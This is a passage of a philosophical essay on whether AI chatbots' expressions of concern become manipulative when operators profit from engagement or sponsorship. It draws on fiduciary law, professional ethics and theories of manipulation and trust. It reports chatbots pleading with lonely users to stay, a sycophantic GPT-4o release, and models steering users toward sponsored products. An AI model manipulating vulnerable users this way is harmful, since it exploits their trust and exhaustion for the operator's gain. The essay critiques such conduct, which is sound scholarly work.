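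The law gives this view some support. Courts impose their strictest duties of loyalty on fiduciaries, people such as trustees and company directors who manage other people's affairs. Valsan reports that Canadian courts have recently looked for an undertaking to act for someone else and a discretionary power over that person's interests. He interprets the power as authority to make decisions on that person's behalf. A chatbot that only talks to the woman cannot sell her house or consent to an operation for her. Her loneliness alone does not settle whether it is a fiduciary. In *Galambos v Perez* (2009), the Supreme Court of Canada held that existing vulnerability is not essential to a fiduciary duty, and Valsan argues that vulnerability is too common to distinguish fiduciaries, since other legal doctrines already protect vulnerable people.

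But many trusted advisers have no such authority. A doctor usually recommends a treatment and leaves the patient to decide, yet *Conflict of Interest*, an encyclopedia entry on health care, notes that people often regard physicians as fiduciaries. Davis's definition doesn't depend on legal status, since a father refereeing a children's match can meet it.

An optician both advises her customers and sells to them. When she shows a customer frames, he knows that she would like to sell him the expensive ones. When she tests his eyes and tells him that he needs stronger lenses, he relies on her judgment, so her profit on lenses creates a conflict of interest. A chatbot's operator can switch between these roles within a single conversation. While the chatbot fixes a spreadsheet, the operator is like any other seller. When the chatbot tells a user that it is worried about her and that she ought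 to log off, the operator becomes an adviser, because the chatbot is assessing how she is and advising her for her own good.

Those words invite exactly the reliance that Davis's definition requires. Some products go further, like the therapist characters on Character.AI that promised confidentiality. An operator whose chatbot offers this kind of judgment takes on a trusted role, morally if not yet in law. In case C, it cannot claim the woman's trust in the first half of the message and then, in the second half, be a mere seller of sleep products. (Whether the law should impose a duty of loyalty on AI companies is a matter for later.)

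She is also in a poor position to protect her own interests. Davis and Johnston (2009), in *Conflict of Interest in Four Professions*, compare medicine with law, accountancy, architecture and engineering. Clients in those four professions are mostly healthy, calm and fairly well informed, so they can insist that a professional avoid a conflict, or use it to negotiate a better price, which patients can seldom do. Someone who hasn't slept for days is more like a patient than like those clients.

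The company has this conflict, though, not the model, which has no salary and, in Wu and colleagues' tests, seldom responded consistently to the size of the commission. Money can bias the people who write the model's instructions, choose the training signals and approve the release, and the woman unknowingly relies on their judgment.

### How other carers handle being paid

Nurses, doctors and therapists earn their living from people in distress, and most of us don't think less of their concern because of it. If payment alone made concern suspect, we would have to distrust every hospital. A nurse on a salary earns the same whether her patient goes home on Tuesday or Friday, so her pay gives her a reason to come to work but very little reason to prolong his stay. A therapist who charges by the session is in a more awkward position, because each client who recovers leaves her with appointments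 to fill.

Paying doctors for each visit can encourage both unnecessary care and more attentive care. In *Physician Reimbursement by Salary or Fee-for-Service* (1987), Hickson, Altemeier and Perrin randomly assigned trainee paediatricians in one clinic to a salary or a fee for each visit. Over nine months, the doctors on fees scheduled 3.7 visits per child, compared with 2.8 for those on salaries. Most of the extra visits that took place were with children who were well, and some went beyond official recommendations. But the doctors on fees also missed fewer recommended check-ups, and their patients made fewer emergency visits.

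Other ways of paying doctors create the opposite temptation, to do too little. Health maintenance organisations (HMOs), American insurers that provide all of a subscriber's care for a fixed annual premium, have often withheld 20% or more of their doctors' pay until the end of the year. Payment then depended on the organisation's finances, which gave the doctors a reason to order fewer tests. A chatbot operator that sells messages is like a doctor paid for each service, while one that charges a flat subscription is like an HMO and has an incentive to cut expensive conversations short.

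Since no payment method is free of such incentives, the professions add rules about particular decisions. CRPO, which regulates psychotherapists in Ontario, allows them to provide therapy only where the client has a reasonable prospect of benefit. If therapy stops working, the therapist must raise the option of ending it. CRPO also considers independence from therapy an important goal of treatment. Under Standard 10.10 of their ethics code (quoted in The Trust's *Risk Management*, a guide to ending treatment), American psychologists must similarly end therapy when it becomes reasonably clear that the client no longer needs it, is unlikely to benefit or is being harmed by it.

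These rules conflict with a retention target. OpenAI's "Code Orange" memo set a target of increasing ChatGPT's daily users by 5% by Christmas. A clinic that told its therapists to increase the number of clients attending each day by the same amount would risk action by its regulator, unless it meant them to find new clients. The comparison is fair to a companion app whose users come because they are lonely, but in one respect unfair to a general assistant, since nobody should be expected to stop using one for help with spreadsheets.

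The American Psychological Association's *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2017) also bars psychologists from soliciting business in person, uninvited, from people whose circumstances make them vulnerable to undue influence. An operator that sends "I've been thinking about you" to bring back someone who confided in its chatbot last week is doing much the same thing for much the same reason, though by notification rather than in person.

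US federal law also makes it a crime to pay or take money for referring patients whose care the government funds, though prosecutors have to prove intent. A separate law bars doctors from sending Medicare patients for certain services, such as laboratory tests, to a business in which the doctor or a close relative has a financial stake, unless an exception applies. This ban applies even if the doctor acted honestly, so Congress was in effect regulating the situation rather than the motive, as Davis and Thompson would recommend.

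The sponsored sleep product in case C closely resembles a kickback, because a manufacturer pays the operator to steer someone who came with a health problem toward its product. Suggesting the operator's own paid plan is more like a therapist suggesting that a client come twice a week, which she may do only if she has reason to think it will help. To meet that standard, an operator would have its chatbot mention the plan to a sleepless user only if the plan were likely to help the user sleep.

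Lawyers have gone furthest in treating conflicts of interest as a matter for organisations. According to Davis and Johnston, one lawyer's conflict generally counts as a conflict for everyone in the firm. Firms therefore check for conflicts before taking on a client, and a lawyer who marries reports his spouse's investments and employer. All lawyers find that they have a conflict from time to time, and they are at fault only if they take the client on without dealing with it. If AI companies followed the same principle, the team that decides how a chatbot talks to distressed people could not call itself independent just because another department sells the advertising.

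Licensing and supervision support all these rules. A trainee therapist discusses her cases with a senior colleague, who may notice if she is seeing one client too often. A regulator can later take away her right to practise. Some professional rules rely on telling clients about the conflict and getting their consent, but whether that would help a chatbot's users is a separate question.

### Can care survive a wage?

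Rules of this kind limit what a carer does for money. Some people worry that payment also changes the caring itself. The sociologist Arlie Hochschild gave this worry its best-known form in *The Managed Heart* (1983), a study of flight attendants at Delta Air Lines. She used the term emotional labour for paid work in which people manage their own feelings to produce a feeling in someone else. Delta's trainers wanted sincere smiles, so they taught attendants to think of the cabin as their own living room and the passengers as guests. Hochschild called this deep acting, because the worker tries to feel the emotion rather than merely display it. She feared that workers who did this on a company's orders would lose touch with their own feelings.

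In *For Love or Money – Or Both?* (2000), the economists Nancy Folbre and Julie Nelson respond to the idea that markets drive out affection. They point out that people choose care work for mixed reasons, and that a childminder can love the children and also need money for rent. Much depends on how carers interpret the payment. Psychological research suggests that people's own motivation weakens when they experience a reward as an attempt to control them, but can grow when they experience it as recognition. Low pay doesn't guarantee loving care either, since it may force devoted carers to find other work. In her 2011 lecture *For Love or Money?*, Nelson describes a general sense that the quality of care depends on what accompanies the tasks as well as on the tasks themselves.

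Folbre and Nelson seem right about people. Most of us have met a paid nurse who cared, and Hochschild's evidence shows that a company can exploit its workers' feelings, but not that it always destroys them. But Folbre and Nelson's reply depends on the carer having feelings before being paid. If present chatbots have none, as Masotti assumes, there are no feelings for payment to drive out or encourage. The operator can train the model to produce the warm sentence directly, without persuading a worker to imagine the aircraft cabin as a living room.

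The people who build a chatbot can still care about users' wellbeing while wanting their own shares in the company to rise. Folbre and Nelson's distinction would apply to them, so a company that rewards staff for each extra point of user retention might weaken their own reasons for protecting users. Nobody seems to have studied this inside an AI company.

### What a trained model could replace

Hochschild also found that the attendants resisted. When Delta and other airlines cut costs in the 1970s and gave them more passengers to look after, some attendants smiled less broadly and for less time. They could limit how much warmth they gave, even when the companies demanded more. Similarly, if a hospital told its nurses to keep lonely patients talking so that fewer beds stood empty, some would refuse, others would comply without enthusiasm, and one might tell a newspaper.

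A developer can similarly train a model to resist an operator's sales pitch. Claude 4.5 Opus recommended the sponsored flight far less often than Grok 4.1 Fast did under the same instruction, and training presumably explains much of the gap. This protection is most valuable when the developer and operator are different companies, because the operator is renting a model whose values it did not choose.

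A chatbot's trained values are a weaker protection than a nurse's conscience because further training can undo them, as Williams and colleagues showed with a safety-trained model. A hospital can dismiss a stubborn nurse, but it can't change what she cares about. A company that both develops and operates a chatbot sets the chatbot's values and decides whether to keep them when they become expensive.

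A hospital's nurses also differ from one another, so one of them is likely to object to a bad order. But every copy of a chatbot has the same training, so if that training left one copy willing to keep sleepless people talking, no other copy will object.

A model can refuse to recommend a payday lender or to beg the user to stay, at least within a conversation, but it is harder for a model to do the equivalent of resigning. When a nurse resigns over an order, the hospital loses her skills and outsiders learn that something is wrong. If a model keeps refusing a profitable instruction, the company can train another version or go back to an older one, and users may never hear of it. Only the staff could resign, such as the OpenAI employee whose doubts about the clingy version of GPT-4o did not stop its release.

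Training a model on a professional code cannot replace the profession. A nurse who refuses an order can cite a code that her employer didn't write. *Trust me, I'm a Professional*, a study of trust and professional ethics, argues that commitment to a code does not require anyone to give up judgment and conscience. A developer could train a model on the same code, and the model might apply it well, but no outside body would support the model when it refused an order or discipline it when it followed one that broke the code. If a therapist in Ontario keeps a client in treatment that has stopped helping, the client can complain to the College of Registered Psychotherapists of Ontario. A woman whose chatbot keeps her talking until morning would usually complain first to the company that profits from the conversation.

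## Does a commercial motive make expressed concern manipulative?

Whether a chatbot that kept a woman talking until morning manipulated her depends on what manipulation is, and philosophers disagree about that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most theories into three rough groups, which define manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure. Some theories define it by what an influence does to a person, and others by what the influencer intended or why he chose that method. A company's profit motive therefore matters a good deal on some accounts and not at all on others.

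Cases A, B and C are a good test of these theories because the chatbot expresses worry in the same words each time but follows them with something different. In Case A it advises the user to ring a friend, in Case B it asks the user to stay and talk, and in Case C it offers a paid plan or a sponsored sleep product.

### Getting around a person's judgment

In the popular picture of subliminal advertising, a hidden message makes people buy a drink without thinking about it. If manipulation has to bypass reason that completely, none of the three replies is manipulative, because the woman reads the words and decides what to do. Under a broader definition, manipulation is any influence that works by something other than rational argument. All three replies would then be manipulative, since they use worry to influence her, but so would graphic warnings about smoking, which few people would call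 manipulative.

Emotions can also be reasonable. Alarm is a sound response to several days without sleep, and a reply that provokes it may help her see her situation clearly. If we accept this, case A is not manipulative, but we still have to work out which emotional appeals are unreasonable, which is the question the idea of bypassing reason was meant to answer.

Massimo Renzo, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, argues that manipulators use their victims' reasoning instead of bypassing it. They exploit a person's efforts to respond to her reasons so that she does either the wrong thing or the right thing for the wrong reason. Case B fits this well if somebody designed the reply to keep the user up. She is considerate, so she takes another's worry seriously, and the reply uses that to keep her from the sleep she needs. A variant of case A would also fit, if the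 chatbot got her to log off to spare its feelings. She would be doing the right thing by going to bed, but for the sake of feelings the chatbot may not have.

In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as hidden influence that intentionally and covertly steers someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how she makes them. They distinguish influences that exploit such a weakness from those that try to correct it, as a nutrition label does by helping shoppers stop and think. Case A tries to correct for the effect of exhaustion on the woman's judgment, while cases B and C exploit it. One of their examples, a drug company aiming advertisements at people it suspects are in a health crisis, closely resembles case C.

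It is less clear what has to be hidden. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, asks whether it is the intended outcome, the psychological mechanism or the way the influence came about. In case B the outcome is obvious, since the chatbot has just asked her to stay. She cannot see that the company may have kept the wording because, in tests, it kept other people typing. But the kind words in case A may have a similar hidden history, so if that is enough to make concern manipulative, the account no longer distinguishes the two cases.

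Some manipulation is overt. In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk borrows an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a trip to New York, which her father, Mike, thinks is too dangerous. All weekend he tells her things like "If you go, your mother and I will be sick with fear!" She feels so guilty that she cancels. Susser and colleagues suspect that most overt guilt trips are failed attempts at covert ones, but Mike's is overt and succeeds. Klenk also objects that if manipulation had to be hidden, it would stop being manipulation once the victim noticed it, which would shift part of the burden from the manipulator to the victim.

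Mike's guilt trip is an expression of concern. Nobody is paying him, and he may be completely sincere. So a speaker can use concern manipulatively without a commercial motive, even when the worry is real.

### Mistakes, pressure and self-interest

Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, compares the manipulator to someone operating a machine with levers for belief, desire and emotion. Each has an ideal, so a belief should be true, for example, and an emotion should suit the situation. The manipulator tries to move his victim's beliefs, desires or emotions away from what the manipulator himself considers ideal.

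On this account, whether an expression of concern is manipulative depends on what someone at the company believes. Case A is not manipulative if the designers think alarm is a fitting response to days without sleep. Case B is manipulative if they think the woman should be in bed but still have the chatbot plead with her to stay. But a product manager who has persuaded himself that long conversations are good for lonely people could approve the same plea without manipulating anyone. The experiments by Moore and colleagues suggest that people easily come to believe what suits their side, so on this account a strong commercial interest could make a company less guilty of manipulation by distorting its staff's judgment. Mike, in Barnhill's story, would not be manipulating Janice either, because he thinks she ought to feel guilty.

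Other philosophers, including Jason Hanna, use an objective standard. They ask whether the belief or emotion really is faulty, so the manager's sincerity is no defence. This standard seems better suited to companies, whose sincere opinions are hard to discover and often suit their interests.

"I'm worried about you" may also be false, which is a problem on every version of the trickery account. If the company wants the woman to believe that something is worried about her, and nothing is, then all three replies trick her. A charity's chatbot would be open to the same charge, so this objection doesn't depend on a commercial motive. The company can reply that she knows she is talking to a program, though people who know this may still respond as if to a mind.

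Some manipulation involves no trick, so some philosophers describe manipulation as pressure that falls short of force. In a 1986 book on informed consent, Faden, Beauchamp and King imagine a doctor who makes clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced he should take it, but does so to stay on good terms with the doctor. They count this as manipulation even though the drug is medically necessary, so sound advice does not excuse the pressure. Case A applies little pressure as written, but it would be manipulative by this standard if the chatbot implied that it would be hurt if its advice were ignored. Case B applies more pressure, because leaving means walking out on someone who has just said she is worried. The people in De Freitas's experiment who kept writing after the chatbot's plea were mostly trying to leave politely. In case C, the woman can decline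 the product without offending anyone.

In *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* (2020), Noggle tries to bring the two ideas together. He argues that this kind of pressure works only if the target acts against her better judgment, which is a kind of mistake. Having a false belief or an unsuitable emotion is another kind, so he concludes that manipulation is always an attempt to get someone to make a mistake. *The Mistake Account of Manipulation* (Noggle 2026) sets out the current form of this theory. The theory describes case B well, because the woman knows she should sleep and the reply works by making her do what she thinks she shouldn't.

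Barnhill defines manipulation as making people fall short of the ideals for belief, desire or emotion, and adds that this must typically, or probably in the circumstances, not serve their interests. If the reply in case A exaggerated the danger a little and its designers knew this, Noggle would count it as manipulation. Barnhill probably would not, because the exaggeration gets the woman to go to bed. On most nights case B is manipulative by Barnhill's definition, but it might not be if the woman were suicidal and the conversation kept her safe until help arrived. Whether case C is manipulative depends largely on whether the product works.

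If a friend exaggerates to get you to bed, many people would say that the exaggeration is manipulative but excusable, and that the plain truth would have been better if it had worked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar case, in which a man manipulates a woman into keeping her resolution to leave an abusive partner. Companies may deserve less leeway than he does. Tarsney argues in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* that AI content should meet stricter standards against deception and manipulation than we ordinarily apply to people. A friend who exaggerates once is using her knowledge of you, whereas a company that builds exaggeration into its chatbot exaggerates to everyone who sounds tired.

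### Not caring whether the method gives reasons

On Klenk's own theory, whether influence is manipulative depends on why the influencer chose his method. Someone manipulates another person if he aims to get her to do, think or feel something and disregards whether his method shows her any reasons she has for it. A typical manipulator would have used the same method even if it had shown her no reasons.

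The line in case B is manipulative if the operator chose it because it kept people in the chat. The same is true of case C if the operator put the worry before the offer because that order sold more. Case A is fine if the operator chose the wording to help tired people see that they need sleep, but it is manipulative if the operator would have used any wording that raised renewals, even though the advice is sound.

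Klenk acknowledges that this makes much ordinary selling manipulative. He accepts the result because he does not treat manipulation as wrong by definition. Parents often get small children to do things without showing them why, and he suspects that this is usually permissible. Calling something manipulative is therefore a weaker criticism on his account than on most others.

| Account | Case A: ring a friend | Case B: stay and talk | Case C: buy something |
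|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason, taken literally | No | No | No |
| Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | No, it corrects for exhaustion | Yes, if the method is hidden | Yes, if the method or the payment is hidden |
| Trickery (Noggle, 1996) | Not if the designers think alarm is fitting | Only if the designers think she should sleep | Only if the designers think the worry or the offer is unjustified |
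| Pressure | Hardly | Yes | Hardly |
| Self-interest (Barnhill) | No | Usually | Depends on the product |
| Indifference to reasons (Klenk) | Depends on why the company chose it | Yes, if chosen to keep her | Yes, if chosen to sell |

Case B comes out worst, though no theory condemns every version of it. Some AI researchers call an influence manipulative if it meets any one of several tests. Klenk objects that such a verdict does not identify the fault or the remedy. Barnhill has suggested elsewhere that, for practical purposes, naming the feature that bothers us matters more than agreeing on a definition. In case B that feature is mainly pressure against the woman's own judgment, and in the sponsored version of case C it is a concealed payment.

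### If the advice is good, who cares who profits?

This attention to motives may seem misplaced. The woman has not slept for days, which is dangerous, and ringing a friend is sensible. Her reason for following the advice is her exhaustion, and that reason would be just as good if the advice came from a charity or a rival company. Rejecting the advice because someone profits from it would be the familiar fallacy of judging a claim by its source, and she would lose a night's sleep as a result.

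Sophie Gibert's work on manipulation strengthens this argument. She holds that wrongful manipulation is wrong only because it infringes some other right, such as a right against deception. On her view, someone who objects to case A must say which right the company infringed. The company told the woman the truth about her condition, took no extra money from her and sent her away. Selfish motives may reflect on the company's character, but it did not wrong her.

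This seems correct about the advice but less convincing about trust. Judging a claim by its source is a fallacy when the evidence is in front of you, but someone who relies on another's word has to consider the source. Klenk points out that people often accept testimony at face value because they think the source is credible. The woman is tired and cannot easily check whether her few lines of typing really showed that she was in danger. If a smoke alarm's maker earned money every time it went off, customers would be right to ask how often it went off without a fire.

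The argument also overlooks what "I'm worried about you" means. The phrase implies that the speaker is talking out of concern for your welfare, whereas "The last train leaves at 11:40" implies nothing about the speaker's motive. If a chatbot uses the phrase because it raised subscription renewals, that implication is false, even if the advice that follows is good. The rule against judging a claim by its source does not apply here, because the claim is about the speaker's own motive.

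Drawing on the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, Chipp-Miller and Davia (2026) argue in *Expressive Action, Meaning, and a New Threat to Deliberative Autonomy* that many actions express something because of the reasons that motivate them. A friend and a nephew who hopes to inherit might bring the same grapes to a hospital bed, but the patient would still care a great deal which of them came out of affection. Motive matters to an expression of concern as it does to the visit, but it matters less to advice, which is more like the grapes.

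### The same message, chosen for two reasons

We can isolate the motive by keeping the words the same. Suppose two operators each test two replies on people who write in the middle of the night, and that both get these invented results:

| Reply | Slept that night | Still subscribed a month later |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm worried about you. Please log off and ring a friend." | 60% | 91% |
| "I'm worried about you. Stay and talk to me." | 35% | 90% |

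The first operator wants people to sleep and the second wants subscriptions, but both choose the first reply. We can suppose that the woman would log off and sleep equally well whichever company sent it.

By one useful measure, the second operator's commercial interest has had no influence on her at all. Qiu and Mei define commercial influence as the difference between what happens with a commercial intervention and what would have happened without it:

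influence = P(x | do(π), u, c) − P(x | do(∅), u, c)

Here x is the outcome that the company wants to promote, π is the commercial intervention, ∅ means no intervention, u stands for the user's preferences and c for the context. They apply this to the chance that a chatbot recommends a product, but x can equally be a particular reply. If the model would have sent the same reply anyway, the difference is zero. This supports the view that motive is irrelevant, at least for a single message. (The baseline is hard to find in practice, because the developer may have trained the model on commercial signals from the start.)

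Suppose both operators repeat the test in December, when more users are lonely, and the second reply, which asks sleepless people to stay, now keeps 93% of subscribers. The first operator changes nothing, but the second switches to that reply. The companies already differed in November, when their messages were identical, because the second was prepared to switch. A woman who trusted both chatbots by then was justified in trusting the first, but her trust in the second was right only by luck.

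Klenk would call the second operator's November message manipulative. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk (2024) discusses a politician, invented by the philosopher Moti Gorin, who gives voters sound arguments only because she thinks such arguments will win. Klenk holds that she still manipulates voters, because she cares only about what works. The second operator resembles her, though an outsider could not tell this from the message's words. Klenk makes the same point about "you promised to give it to me!", which can be part of a guilt trip or of a harmless conversation.

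Klenk's theory also counts the first operator as manipulative, because the operator chose the reply that got most people to sleep without asking whether it showed them why they should. Klenk says explicitly that policymakers who steer people for their own good act manipulatively if they choose their methods this way. To pass his test, an operator might pick the reply after which most users could explain the next morning why they had needed to stop. That reply would probably mention what days without sleep do to a person's judgment. His theory therefore groups the helpful company with the greedy one and distinguishes both from a company that wants its users to understand.

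Klenk distinguishes acting manipulatively from being manipulated, and his theory covers only the first. The second operator acts manipulatively in November, since it would have sent whatever kept subscribers. But the woman got a sound message that she could have endorsed in the morning, and it is hard to see what she has lost apart from a true belief about why she received it. How a company selects its messages is part of what makes its conduct manipulative, but whether a particular message also wrongs its reader depends on its content and effects.

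An operator cannot justify choosing a tone that suits the business by arguing that every answer has some tone and that any tone will affect a tired person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a good reply to arguments of this kind. Passengers on a packed subway train cannot help bumping into one another, and Jones uses this to shove a rival out of the door to make him late for a job interview. The fact that some bumping was inevitable does not excuse Jones.

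### When nobody meant to manipulate

Jones and Mike both know what they are doing, but there may be nobody at a chatbot company who knowingly does the same. Nobody at OpenAI asked for the clingy version of GPT-4o that it released in April 2025, and De Freitas and his co-authors could not say whether anyone had wanted the pleas they found in companion apps. Klenk mentions software that tests several designs of a web page and automatically installs the most successful one, so the page's owner may never learn that the design uses a trick.

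Noggle's 1996 account of manipulation is hard to apply to chatbots because it requires someone who regards the victim's new emotion as unfitting. A model may have no view about what is fitting, and perhaps no employee ever read the chatbot's plea. On that account, a plea that kept a million people awake would not be manipulative if training alone had produced it. One could accept this and use another term, such as the philosopher Sven Nyholm's "manipulation-like" influence. But a user stays up for the same reasons whether a copywriter or a training run produced the plea.

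Some philosophers doubt that manipulation has to be intentional. Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents make the relatives feel guilty, and that seems to be the point of giving them, but Joan doesn't consciously intend it. If she can manipulate people without meaning to, a company may be able to do so too.

One way to fill the gap is to look at the system's function. Klenk argues that a web page that makes it hard to cancel a subscription has the function of keeping subscribers, which explains the design even if no designer meant to trap anyone. Similarly, if a plea survived training because it kept people typing, keeping people typing is its function. A user could object to it on those grounds without proving what anyone at the company intended.

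In *Chatbots shouldn't use emojis* (2023), the ethicist Véliz writes that we can guess at the motives of people who play on our emotions and hold them to account, but chatbots are not moral agents and cannot be responsible for what they do. A theory of manipulation also risks condemning every chatbot. In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk doubted that machines could aim to reveal reasons, since most could not even grasp causes, but he has since said that a theory that counts all generative AI as manipulative would not be helpful. Current models can explain quite well why someone needs sleep, so it makes more sense to ask what their developers rewarded them for saying.

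Marcia Baron argues that manipulation requires only that someone aims to get another person to do what they want and is reckless about how. By that standard, a company's choice of target can be manipulative even if nobody writes "please stay". It is enough that someone chose to maximise return visits and ignored a known risk that the system would do this through clingy messages. Whether OpenAI was reckless in releasing the clingy GPT-4o depends on how clearly its testers warned it, which the company and its employees describe differently.

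A company that overlooked the risk may still have been negligent. On this view, an algorithm manipulates people if its designers took too little care to prevent it. Farina, in *From knowing too little to knowing too much*, likewise follows Klenk in arguing that AI systems that read people's emotions could manipulate them unintentionally, through a lack of care. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in April 2025, and a reasonable critic could call that careless. A practical merit of this view is that companies can act on it by testing.

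Negligence is a poor definition of manipulation. A careless driver who hits a cyclist has done something wrong, but he has not attacked the cyclist. Similarly, a company's carelessness explains why it is to blame for a message, but not what was wrong with the message. It seems best to judge whether a line manipulates by its function, or its tendency to make people act against their own judgment, and to judge how much to blame the company by what it was optimizing for and what precautions it took. A start-up that had never heard of the problem in 2023 would deserve less blame than a company that selects for return visits today, after the withdrawal of the GPT-4o update and the experiments on farewells.

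### What the profit adds

If manipulation is defined as pressure, or as literally bypassing reason, profit makes no difference to whether a message is manipulative. "Please don't go" puts the same pressure on a user when it comes from a charity's chatbot. Profit only makes a company more likely to keep using the plea.

On Barnhill's account, a profit motive matters when it conflicts with the user's interests. An operator that charges per message is therefore more likely to manipulate the user, in Barnhill's sense, than one that charges a flat fee.

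A commercial motive gives designers a reason to provoke excessive worry and a reason to convince themselves that the worry is justified. On Noggle's original account, provoking it is manipulation if they know it is excessive, but not if they believe it is justified. Only an objective standard removes this incentive to deceive themselves. For Susser and colleagues, the motive matters most when the company hides it. In the sponsored version of case C, the woman thinks that her sleeplessness prompted the recommendation, but a manufacturer's payment did.

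On Klenk's account, a commercial motive is neither necessary for manipulation nor enough to prove it. Choosing words because they sell is one way of not caring whether they give people reasons, but a non-profit health service would show the same indifference if it used whichever message frightened the most people into going to bed. A company could also make money without being manipulative in Klenk's sense, if it earned its subscriptions by explaining things well and chose its wording for that purpose.

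Patricia Greenspan suggests that manipulation, when wrong, is wrong because it violates the terms of the relationship between the two people. Buyers expect a car dealer to say he would hate to see them miss a bargain, and they discount it. They don't expect such sales talk from an adviser. An operator that takes on that role and then uses the woman's trust to sell her a sleep product therefore does something worse than the dealer, even if both want only the sale.

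## Must the company share the user's stakes for its chatbot's concern to count?

Under the shared-stakes condition, an appeal like "I'm worried about you" is legitimate only if whoever makes it stands to gain or lose along with the person addressed. Similarly, a buyer would have more reason to believe a car dealer who had to pay for every repair in the car's first five years. The term "shared-stakes condition" has no settled source and covers a family of views that differ about who must have the stakes.

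The speaker version requires the chatbot itself to have something to lose if the sleepless woman spends another night awake. The operator version requires the company behind the chatbot to do worse when she does worse, as a landlord who lives in the building goes cold when the boiler fails. The arrangement version requires a contract, a price or a law that makes the company lose when she is harmed. A health insurer has this kind of stake in its customers' health because it has agreed to pay their hospital bills.

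A company can satisfy the operator version by luck. It might earn most from contented users now, but more from unhappy ones after a change of owner or prices. A good arrangement would still protect users after the company's preferences changed.

### Does care require something to lose?

In *Processed Empathy*, O'Driscoll and Dechant, a clinical psychologist and a computer scientist, come closest to defending the speaker version. They argue that what happens to a living thing matters to it because it has to keep working to stay alive and can be hurt or die. On their view, people feel for one another because they understand how fragile life is. A chatbot can describe sadness and predict a comforting reply, but they think it cannot care because it runs on hardware that is indifferent to its own survival. They borrow a comparison from Bekkers and Ciaunica, that a computer can simulate a rainstorm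 perfectly without getting wet.

Simulated rain isn't wet, but a machine that simulates someone doing sums gets real answers. The two sides dispute whether caring is more like getting wet or more like doing sums, so comparing a chatbot's concern to simulated rain assumes what it needs to show. Masotti cites Dorsch and Deroy's claim that there is some consensus that emotions involve bodily processes tied to survival. Díaz and Blatter describe a less settled field, in which some theorists identify an emotion with a bodily state, while others identify it with an evaluation of the situation and treat the pounding heart as a consequence. A machine could more plausibly have emotions if the second group is right.

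Even if O'Driscoll and Dechant are right about biology, two people can both be mortal without sharing the same stakes. A therapist will die one day, but she loses nothing tonight if her client lies awake. Their requirement concerns the capacity to care, and nearly every human being meets it, including con men and others who don't care about us at all. It also doesn't distinguish between the four replies to the sleepless woman, so it cannot explain why sending her to a friend seems better than keeping her up.

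O'Driscoll and Dechant also seem to recognise that the company matters. They object to companion apps optimising for engagement, and they want developers to be liable when a chatbot instigates harm. They also propose judging such products by how much users engage with other people. These proposals belong with the operator and arrangement versions, and would be just as useful if chatbots turned out to have feelings.

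A related complaint is that a bond with a chatbot is one-sided. In *How to feel about emotionalized artificial intelligence?*, Weber-Guskar (2021) finds this argument from lack of mutuality weaker than it first appears. One of her examples is Lydia, who lives alone in New York during the first wave of the pandemic and tells Replika about her anxieties and hopes. Lydia knows that Replika is not a living being. Weber-Guskar suggests that users like her may, without being deluded, imagine that their companion has feelings, as readers do with characters in a novel.

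Weber-Guskar admits that the comparison with Anna Karenina is imperfect, because nobody can interact with a fictional character. That difference matters a good deal for expressions of concern, since a chatbot can ask its user to stay up and talk. She also considers only healthy people who have other company, and leaves aside cases where someone uses a machine to exploit a person's dependence on it. Her defence may answer the worry that the chatbot has no stakes, but it does not address the worry that its owner's stakes conflict with the user's.

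### Self-interest or goodwill

A respectable theory of trust supports the operator version. The political scientist Russell Hardin held that I trust you when I think it is in your interest to take my interests seriously. He gives the reason in his 2002 book, as quoted by InterPARES Trust: "You value the continuation of our relationship". If our dealings will continue only while I am content with how you treat me, you have your own reason to treat me well. Hardin called this encapsulated interest, because your interests come to contain mine. A company that depends on renewals seems to fit this description, whether or not anyone there is fond of its customers.

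For Hardin, being able to predict someone's behaviour is not enough for trust. *Trust, Distrust, and Power* (Farrell, 2004) repeats Hardin's example of my holding a gun to your head. You have an overwhelming interest in doing what I say, but I am so certain of this that the question of trust does not arise.

In *Trust and Antitrust*, the philosopher Annette Baier thought that trust requires more than self-interest because to trust someone is to rely on their goodwill, which is why people we trust can betray us. Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, he might have disappointed them but would not have let them down, because they had never relied on his goodwill.

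Her example of a shopkeeper resembles the case of a chatbot's operator. After someone has poisoned food on the shelves, customers may rely on the shopkeeper's concern for his profits to make him guard against poisoners. They may also trust him to want them unharmed, at least as long as this doesn't interfere with his profits. Most users could probably say the same of an AI company, but they need to know what it would do if their wellbeing conflicted with its profits.

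Baier also describes trust as letting someone look after a particular thing, with some discretion about how. A babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple has gone beyond what the parents entrusted to her, even if she meant well. Someone who confides in a friend usually trusts her to listen and keep what she hears to herself. In case C, the woman tells the chatbot about her sleeplessness, and the operator uses this to time a sale. On Baier's account, that misuses what she entrusted to the chatbot, even if the product works.

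The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* uses the example of a sexist employer to argue against Hardin. The employer treats his female employees well because he wants to keep them around so that he can daydream about them. His interest in continuing the relationship gives him a reason to serve enough of their interests that they stay, but few people would call him trustworthy. An operator could similarly serve users just well enough that they renew.

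Goodwill may not be enough. The philosopher Karen Jones argues that the trusted person must also be moved by the thought that someone is counting on them. A company with this attitude would treat a user's dependence on a nightly conversation as a reason to be careful, while a company that merely valued the user's business might welcome it.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one difficulty with Baier's view is that we often trust strangers to behave decently without supposing that they feel anything for us. "Goodwill" could be broadened to include conscientiousness and other decent motives, but Jones came to worry that the word would then mean little more than having some positive motive. Other philosophers replace goodwill with moral integrity or a commitment to a social norm. These accounts may suit companies better, since it is easier to imagine a company's staff following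 a rule about tired users than feeling affection for a million of them.

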